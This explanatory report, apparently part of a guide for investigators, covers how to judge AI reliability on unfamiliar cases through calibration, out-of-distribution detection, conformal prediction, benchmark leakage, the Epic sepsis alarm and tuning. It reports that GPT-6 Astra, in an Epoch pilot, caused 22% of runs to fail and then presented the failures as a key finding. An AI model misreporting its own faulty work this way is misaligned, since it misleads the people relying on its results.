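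Membership tests use a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Most rely on a model's tendency to give each successive word a higher probability, and so a lower "surprise", in text it has trained on. The tester averages the surprise over the whole text and calls the text a "member" if the average is below some limit.

A model also predicts clichés, standard contract clauses and simple prose well, whether or not it has seen that exact text. A document that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens may leave hardly any trace. On models with published training data, where researchers can check the answers, tests of whether a model has seen a text have often done little better than guessing. Some tests that seemed to work had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so they may have detected only the age of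 the writing. The tests do better on passages that were repeated many times in the training data.

Even a test that beats guessing may be of little use for a single document. Suppose a test flags 60% of the texts that were in the training data and 40% of those that weren't. If a document had a 50% chance of being in the training data, a positive result raises that chance only to 60%. Many tests also need word probabilities that commercial services may not provide. Asking the model whether it has read a document is no better, because the model generates its reply as it does any other text.

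An investigator usually doesn't need to know whether a particular email was in the model's training data, because a model can recognize a bribe in an email it has never seen and can miss one in a style it has seen in only a few examples. Membership in the training data matters in a copyright dispute, or when someone suspects that a developer trained a model on the questions of a published test.

Almost any investigator can use the training cut-off date as outside evidence. Many developers state this date, and their training text contains little or no material from after it. Uzunoglu and colleagues used cut-off dates to make sure their models could not have seen the answers. The cut-offs were June and August 2024, and the test materials first appeared in the database between November 2024 and September 2025.

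A model can't have learned in pretraining about a payment app that launched after its cut-off date, and it may or may not have learned about one that launched earlier. Coverage of the last few months before the cut-off is often thin, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. Later training stages can add newer material. A model with web search can also look things up, so the date describes only what the model knows unaided.

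An investigator can compare the model's cut-off date with the period that the messages cover. If the cut-off is January 2026 and the messages run from 2024 to October 2026, the last nine months may contain apps, code words and company names that the model has never seen. A person should read a larger share of the messages from those months, and of messages with private nicknames, whatever their date.

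## Can the system itself tell when it is out of its depth?

Most learned systems attach a confidence score to each answer, but users can't always rely on it to be low when a case is unfamiliar. The classifier rated each of the slang messages 99% likely to be irrelevant. The same scores can still be accurate on average.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, an investigator sorts labelled test messages by the system's stated confidence and counts the correct answers in each group. An invented test on 10,000 messages might come out like this:

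| Stated confidence | Messages | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 90% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 90% |
| 99% | 7,000 | 6,930 | 99% |

This system is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 60 of the 7,000 messages in the bottom row are in slang, and that the system gets 50 of them wrong. It gets only 20 of the other 6,940 wrong, so its accuracy for the row is still 99%. On slang, however, it is right 17% of the time, while its stated confidence is 99%. The table doesn't show this because it sorts messages by confidence, not by kind.

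Neural networks are often overconfident, and developers commonly correct this with temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, choosing the number so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled cases. Because the same number applies to every case, the correction can't single out a particular kind of input, such as slang. It may also stop working when the cases change. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) applied temperature scaling to a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, then tested the classifier on photographs converted from colour to grey. Accuracy fell from 98% to 81%, and randomly chosen predictions were wrong nearly twice as often as the confidence scores implied.

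### Searching for confident errors

People who look for a system's mistakes often start with the answers it is least sure of, which doesn't help them find confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presented the first algorithm for finding such errors. It needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of how the system works inside. An earlier project had instead paid people to think up cases that would fool a classifier.

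The algorithm starts with the cases to which the system gave one particular answer with more than 65% confidence. For an investigator, that answer would be "irrelevant". The algorithm divides these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description, such as messages that contain one word and lack another. A person then checks one case from each group. After that, the algorithm repeatedly picks a group and draws a random case from it, and the person gives the correct label. It favours groups that have yielded many errors, but adds a bonus for groups it has hardly sampled, in case they contain more errors.

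The researchers tested this on four datasets. The first two were sentences from film websites, with some kinds of sentence removed from the training data. For the third, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews of electronics judged reviews of books. For the fourth, a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. When a fifth of the confident cases could be checked, the search did better than checking cases at random or checking the least confident predictions. It also did better than two methods that picked the cases least similar to the training data, although those methods had access to that data. On the pet pictures, the search repeatedly selected from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and selected less often from white cats, which the training data had covered.

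The method depends on errors clumping together and on the available features distinguishing the clumps. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise no algorithm would do better than a blind search. Errors are likely to clump when whole kinds of case have been removed from the training data. Messages that use slang would probably clump too, but ones like "same place as last time" might be scattered among harmless messages.

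Maurer and Bennette (2018) later questioned what should count as a discovery. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, they point out that 35% of predictions made with 65% confidence should be wrong, so they divide the number of errors found by the number the confidence scores imply. If a person checks 50 cases with an average confidence of 80%, about 10 should be wrong. Finding 10 errors therefore reveals nothing new, while finding 30 gives a ratio of 3.

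The 2016 search was not designed for this measure and did less well on it. Bennette and colleagues found that its ratio was close to 1 on pictures of pets and of shoes. Their own search makes small changes to each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A person then checks the pictures that needed unusually little change given how confident the classifier was. On the pet pictures, where the confidence scores were nearly right on average, the first 20 checks found four times as many errors as the scores implied. The errors were generally dogs with light fur or on a light background, which the classifier had called cats. This is the same situation as in the invented table, but with a real classifier.

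Some of the 2016 team later worked on systems that act, such as driverless cars. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) describes a car whose sensors can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. Because the two situations look the same to the car, a person correcting its mistakes might mark its behaviour as fine nine times and wrong once in what it registers as a single situation. Under a majority vote, that situation would count as safe. The method instead estimates how likely the situation is to be a blind spot, so that the car can ask a person for help there. At the time, the researchers had tested it only in video games, with a simulated person.

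### Can a detector recognize unfamiliar input?

The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of unfamiliar cases but doesn't show which cases they are. Researchers call the attempt to identify them out-of-distribution detection. Some detectors flag a case when the system gives no answer a high probability, and others when the nearest training example is far away, as on the soil map. Developers usually have to build these detectors from familiar cases alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up.

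*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar cases can learn to detect unfamiliar ones in general. Learning this in general would mean that, with enough familiar cases, the algorithm's error approached the lowest possible error, whatever the unfamiliar cases looked like and however common they were.

The simplest reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose the message "see you at the usual place" occurs in both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of conversation, and let α be the share of its occurrences that are in the unfamiliar kind. A detector that never flags the message is wrong in a share α of cases, and one that always flags it is wrong in a share 1 − α, so flagging is better only if α is above one half. But the training data contain only familiar conversations and are the same whatever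 α is, so no algorithm can use them to always make the better choice.

Detection can also be impossible without overlap, because a finite number of familiar examples fits infinitely many possible borders between familiar and unfamiliar. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that it remains impossible even when the detector can be of any type and the number of examples has no fixed limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors that only rank cases by how unfamiliar they seem and leave the cut-off to the user.

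Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions. For example, a detector can learn to separate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones if every unfamiliar case is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar cases also all lie within a limited range, one can state in advance how many examples are enough. Comparing each new case with its nearest training examples can work in this situation.

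A detector would probably catch an investigator's scanned passports, because they differ enough from office emails, but it would probably miss a bribe discussed in ordinary office language. Fang and colleagues suggest that detection may be impossible for some cases this close to the familiar ones, though they leave the question open. Their theorems rule out a detector that works for everything, but they don't imply that a particular detector will fail at a particular task, and many do well on standard tests. A vendor who advertises a universal detector should be able to name the kinds of unfamiliar input on which it was tested.

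### Conformal prediction: a guarantee on average

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, which is larger when the system is less certain. Suppose an investigator wants to sort messages into payments, meetings, travel and personal matters, and can accept that the set will omit the correct category 10% of the time. The steps are:

1. Set aside 199 labelled messages that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
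2. For each of them, subtract from 1 the probability that the system gave to the correct category. The result is the message's score, and a high score means that the system did badly on it.
3. Sort the 199 scores and take the 180th smallest as the limit. (The calibration cases and one new message make 200, and 90% of 200 is 180.) Suppose the limit is 0.8.
4. For each new message, list every category whose score would be no higher than 0.8, which means every category with a probability of at least 20%.

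If the system gives a new message 55% for payments, 30% for meetings, 10% for travel and 5% for personal matters, the set contains payments and meetings.

The guarantee follows from counting. The correct category of the new message also has a score, although the investigator can't see it. If the message comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 180 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct category. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds even if the system is bad or its probabilities are not calibrated, but a bad system will often produce sets too large to be useful.

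It requires the 200 messages to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them would have been equally likely. Random draws from one collection are exchangeable, but calibration messages from an old inquiry and new messages from a different one generally are not, in which case the 90% no longer holds.

Even when the messages are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases and over kinds of message. With any one set of 199 calibration cases, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about two percentage points. Averaging over kinds of message is a more serious problem. If 5% of messages are in slang, the prediction sets can be wrong for all of them and still be right 90% of the time overall, as long as they are right for about 95% of the rest. The problem is worse for relevance. If only 1% of messages are relevant, a system that always answers "irrelevant"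 is right 99% of the time, which more than satisfies the guarantee.

The investigator can get a stronger guarantee by calibrating only on relevant messages. With 199 of those, the same steps ensure that the set includes "relevant" for at least 90% of relevant messages on average. But if only 1% of messages are relevant, the investigator would have to read about 19,900 random messages to find that many. The investigator could also calibrate separately for slang in the same way, but only if they already knew that the slang existed.

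### Do language models know their own limits?

A language model can state its confidence in words, and early research was encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities that their answers were correct. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have been less reassuring, especially on long tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. The researchers then offered the models nine paid jobs in a row, about half of which the models could do, with $1 for each success and a $1 penalty for each failure. All the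 models stayed overconfident after seeing their own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half of the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

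| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. Among failed attempts, the share that the reviewer rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT, though, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the reviewer became less confident but no better at telling the two apart. Agreement between models is not a safe check either. When the three models predicted the outcome before any work had started, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

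The stronger models released since these experiments may assess their own abilities more accurately, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing them. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could solve, although the Claude family was an exception.

Some questions have no answer, or lack the information needed to answer them. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gave 20 models more than 35,000 such questions, including one that gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. They often made up the missing information, or gave a definite answer despite expressing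 doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to decline it. Users who can see the reasoning may therefore benefit from checking it for doubts that the final answer leaves out.

Developers can train models to say "I don't know" when they can't solve a problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious reward scheme, which gives full reward for success, partial reward for "I don't know" and none for an error, can produce a model that always gives up. Once nearly all of the model's attempts end in "I don't know", the training algorithm has too few successes to learn from. The paper's alternative gives extra weight to outcomes that have become rare. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition,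 its most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a very good trade-off, but the figures imply that at least about a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step of a simulated household task how likely it was to complete the task. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The model mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it. It was much less able to tell whether a particular attempt was going wrong, which is often what a user needs to know. Both this study and the one on mathematics used small open models, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

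### What a user may infer from a confident answer

A score of 90% can mean that about nine in ten answers with that score are right, but only if an investigator has compared the system's scores with labels on a random sample from the collection at hand. Without this check, the scores are at best a ranking, which still helps investigators decide which messages to read first and which doubtful ones to pass to a person. Some scores, such as the match scores police get from face-recognition searches, may not be probabilities at all.

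A high confidence score doesn't show that the case is familiar or that the system had the information it needed. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts whether students will pass a mathematics course from their activity on its website. Most earlier students who spent little time on the videos already knew the material, so the system learned to associate little viewing with passing. It then confidently predicts a pass for a student who watches little because they are struggling, and the teacher doesn't step in. The system has no data on students' prior knowledge, so its confidence can't take that into account.

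An investigator who has a person check only the messages the system is unsure about will miss the slang. That person also has to read some of the messages the system rejected with 99% confidence.

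## Why does success on other tasks not show that a system can do this one?

When the training data are secret and the confidence scores are unreliable, people mostly judge a system by how well it has done elsewhere. The developer may have published test results, the system may top a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), or the user may have tried it on a few things and been impressed. These results all come from other cases, and they can mislead even when the task sounds the same. For example, predicting sepsis in hospital patients turned out to be a different task in different hospitals.

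### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, like the message classifier that gave weights to "offshore" and "invoice".

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive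 Care* reports that only 12% of its alarms were right.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the model matched Epic's best figure in one place and did worse than chance in another. A hospital with only Epic's figures couldn't tell how well the model would work there.

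One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alarm that relies on those orders tends to go off after someone has noticed the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that Epic had scored the model against sepsis labels that weren't based on clinical criteria.

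In 2022 Epic released a second version without these flaws, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients, and reported an area of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues then tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and got 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported Epic's figure. They set the threshold in each system so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The last row of the table is calculated from the figures above it.

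| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of scored cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases found | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

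The thresholds differ most. Emory's threshold of 37 would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have caused many more false alarms at Emory. MetroHealth has the highest area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than of Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model found 42% of the cases there.

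Even that figure covers only treated cases, because the study's definition of sepsis required a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted that patient as not having it. An investigator has the same problem with relevant messages that the test set's labellers missed.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a prediction. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If each high score counts as a prediction that sepsis will begin within four hours, only 2% to 4% of those predictions were right. A vendor could truthfully quote either range for the same model and patients.

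### Why the results change from place to place

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is now used on. The simplest type is a change in the mix of easy and hard cases. Infections that develop in hospital are medically more complicated than those patients already have when they arrive, and Wong and colleagues think the new sepsis model is worse at catching them.

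Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 80% of the cases that begin in the emergency department and 40% of the rest. At Emory, where 72% of cases begin there, it would find 69% overall. At Michigan, where 39% begin there, the same model would find 56%. If a developer published the two rates separately, each hospital could calculate its own overall rate, but this only helps with differences somebody has thought to measure.

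A worse problem arises when a system relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. The pet classifier that had only seen black dogs relied on colour, so a test on more black dogs would have given it an excellent score.

Suppose in an old inquiry, every relevant message contained both the word "offshore" and the signature line of one bank, and almost no other message contained either. An algorithm could then learn any of the weights below. Every message again starts at −4.6. The last two columns show the probability each classifier gives a relevant message.

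| Classifier | Weight of "offshore" | Weight of signature | Old inquiry (both present) | New inquiry ("offshore" only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 80% | 17% |
| C | 0 | 6 | 80% | 1% |

The three classifiers score practically the same on the old inquiry's messages, however large the test is. But on a new inquiry into a different bank, A works and C finds nothing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many possible models score equally well on the test but behave differently in use, and the training data and the test don't determine which one the developer gets.

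In one experiment, the researchers trained several copies of a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training. They did about equally well on an ordinary test, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The developer couldn't have used the ordinary test to identify which copies would do well on the new camera.

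Test results for one version of a system are also limited evidence about the next version. If a developer retrains a classifier and it gets the same test score as before, the new version may still rely on different cues.

Developers can look for such problems by keeping a whole source out of training, as in the camera experiment. With labelled messages from five old inquiries, they could train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each inquiry has been left out once. If recall is 85%, 82%, 84%, 80% and 31%, the 31% is more informative than the average of 72%. They can also remove a cue, such as the signature lines, from the test messages and see whether the scores fall, but only if they already suspect that cue.

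### Benchmark scores and real work

General language models have far more test results than a sepsis alarm, because developers and outside groups run them on dozens of public benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of these results into one index. In autumn 2026, Epoch also tried models on its own employees' work.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its own employees.

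*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. A result that meets most requirements can still be unusable, and even a small chance of failing each requirement adds up. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, reported a similar pattern on office tasks with thousands of messy input files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

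A model may also miss the requirements that matter most. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even if most of the work was fine, anyone who relied on that finding would have been wrong.

Epoch published another round of results in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, so someone choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

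The exact size of that gap is unreliable because the tasks are few and come from a single employer. No model met the standard, but Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. In the November round, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. So the models were already useful at Epoch, but no one could have told from the index which jobs to give them.

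Results can vary just as much within one company. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents in October 2026, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions. The rates were 29% for building environments in which to train and test models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that the rates also depend on which tasks its researchers choose to hand over. Still, a manager who had seen the agents monitor training runs for a month would probably have expected them to succeed at writing that code much more than 25% of the time.

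### When the test questions are in the training data

A benchmark score can also overstate a model's ability on the kind of task the benchmark tests. People post test questions and answers online, in forums and papers, and developers collect training text from the web. A model trained on a question may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without having been trained on them, but a quarter of the problems, no easier or harder than the rest, have leaked into its training data. If it gets all the leaked ones right, its score is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. A second model that was trained on none of the problems and can solve 65% of them would rank lower.

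Epoch AI warns that models may have been trained on the exact questions in the benchmarks it reports, and it blocks automated programs from its logs to avoid adding to the problem. A score can also be misleading without a leak, because developers can train a model intensively on the type of problem a benchmark contains, much as a school can teach to an exam.

Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, compared results on GDPval, a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, with results on an extended version it keeps private.

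| Model | Public version | Private extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

The model with the lowest public score has the highest private score. We would expect this if some models had trained more than others on the public tasks or close imitations of them. But it isn't proof, because the added tasks may be harder and may call for somewhat different skills. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. Whatever the cause, the public ranking was a poor guide for someone choosing a model for similar work.

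According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden questions in its index from 20% to 45% in two quick updates in September 2026. It also replaced some tests that had become too easy. Over about a week, Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two and then to zero. This could have happened without a change to either model, so much of a small lead on such an index may come from the choice of tests.

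Investigators have one advantage here. Messages from a recently seized phone are unlikely to be in anybody's training data, so if an investigator labels some of them for a test, the model can't have memorized the answers. (Using the same test again and again causes a different problem, which comes up with tuning.)

### What users conclude from their own experience

People who distrust published scores often try a system themselves. They ask it a few hard questions, see good answers and assume it can handle easier ones. That assumption is usually right about people, because someone who can solve a differential equation can nearly always add fractions.

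In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a language model get something right or wrong judge where else it will succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 tasks from two benchmarks. The judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them, but they often didn't match where the models succeeded. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

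A stronger model can produce worse results than a weaker one if people can't tell which questions to withhold from it. In an invented example, an older model can answer 70 of 100 questions. Its weaknesses are obvious, so people give it only 50 of the questions, and it gets 48 right. A stronger model can answer 85, which impresses people so much that they give it 90, and it gets 77 right and 13 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $10, the older model earns $28 and the stronger one loses $53.

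In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with access to it were significantly more productive. On another task, 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it, according to the newsletter One Useful Thing, whose author, Ethan Mollick, was one of the researchers. This result shows that skilled people can fail to notice when they have moved from a task the model does well to one it does badly. It doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers had looked for a problem on which GPT-4 would be wrong but convincing, and had found it hard to come up with one.

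GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that problem. But the weaknesses of better models aren't necessarily easier to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to a human expert at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for an ordinary user to notice.

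The way a model writes can also mislead users about its accuracy. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence.

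Users might learn a system's weak spots with practice, but only if they find out when it was wrong. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds. An investigator using a search system sees every false hit but nothing the system missed, so even a year of practice may teach them little about its recall. The lawyers in the 1985 train-accident experiment had the same problem, and they greatly overestimated how much they had found.

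Practice with a good AI system can even make people less careful. One Useful Thing also describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who used high-quality AI became lazier and less skilled in their own judgement. If the same happens to investigators, the better a system has done on past cases, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

### What does carry over

Results on other tasks are still some evidence that a system can do this one. A general language model learns from such varied text that most of what it can do was never a separate goal of its training. Models that do well on one demanding test also tend to do well on others, which is why it makes sense to combine the tests into an index.

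Some of the better evidence comes from tasks that a model can't have practised much. Slay the Spire is a strategy game nearly ten years old, with plenty of written advice online. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. To see how much of this was prior knowledge, Epoch's researchers had models play the sequel, which only came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so this doesn't mean that the model played the new game better. But a model that had merely memorized advice about the original should have done badly, and it didn't. (Top human players win about 95% in the sequel.)

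Controlling robots is further from a language model's usual work. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the improvement extends to tasks the model was not explicitly trained on. Fable 5.2 also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and training on related material could explain part of the gain, but a gain this large is hard to dismiss.

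The same trend appears in paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best system's success rate rose from 2.5% when the index first appeared to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Progress on benchmarks therefore does extend to real projects, but the best system still failed on about five out of six, far more than a client would have expected from benchmark results.

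A big difference in general ability is therefore a good reason to try the stronger model first, but a difference of a few points on an index isn't. An investigator can't use either to predict what share of the relevant messages a model will find. Similarly, the second version of the sepsis alarm did better than the first in all four health systems, so a fifth could reasonably use their results to choose between the versions, but not to set its threshold, because the threshold that found the same share of cases ranged from 14 to 37 among the four.

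## How does tuning on examples from the user's own field work, and how can it mislead?

Tuning means adapting an existing system to a new field, as when a hospital uses data from its own past patients to set the threshold of its sepsis alarm. Users can change the threshold, the written instructions, the material they supply with each case, or the system's weights. These changes fix different faults, so it helps to know why a system fails before choosing one.

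| What changes | What it needs | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Scores and labelled cases | Too many misses or too many false hits | A bad ranking |
| Instructions | An expert who can say what counts | A misread definition | Abilities the model lacks |
| Supplied examples or reference material | Documents, a glossary, labelled samples | Unfamiliar vocabulary, missing knowledge | Gaps the user doesn't know about |
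| Weights | Often hundreds of labelled examples, and access to the weights | Vocabulary, or a way of sorting that is hard to describe | Isolated missing facts, at least not reliably |

Moving the threshold is the easiest change. *Case Study* (Emory, 2025) describes a legal team that sorted 7,100 documents by nine issues, using a language model that scored each document from 1 to 4. The team normally counted scores of 3 and 4 as hits. For two important issues it also counted 2s, because in tests this found many more relevant documents with a tolerable number of false hits. But moving the threshold can't change how a system ranks cases. The slang messages all have a probability of 1%, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch every harmless message without a scoring word.

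New instructions help when a model misreads what counts as relevant. If an investigator asks for "payments to officials" and the model leaves out gifts and hotel stays, adding a sentence to the instructions may fix it. Emory's team went through four rounds of instructions, and by the last round the model found every relevant document in the tuning set for two of the nine issues, with no false hits. The model kept returning false hits for an issue tied to particular dates and parties, so the team added keyword searches and filters.

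Rewording a model's instructions has limits. *HALLMARK* (2026) tuned the instructions of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for spotting invented references. The small model improved, but the larger Claude Opus 4.7 caught far more invented references with untuned instructions, at a similar rate of false alarms. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model checked whether claims were supported, and it got 49 of 120 test cases wrong with every set of instructions, the original and seven alternatives.

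If the model lacks knowledge, an investigator can supply a glossary of the slang, a list of nicknames, or the earlier messages that explain "same place as last time". The investigator can correct a glossary in a minute, and can use a few labelled messages to show the model a distinction that is hard to put into words. But a glossary contains only what somebody already knows, so it won't help the model recognize a code word that nobody suspects.

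Further training can teach a small classifier new vocabulary, because fifty labelled slang messages let it assign weights to the slang words. It can also teach a language model to sort cases consistently, but it is a poor way to add individual facts. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), training meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge reduced its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%.

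### Choosing the tuning examples

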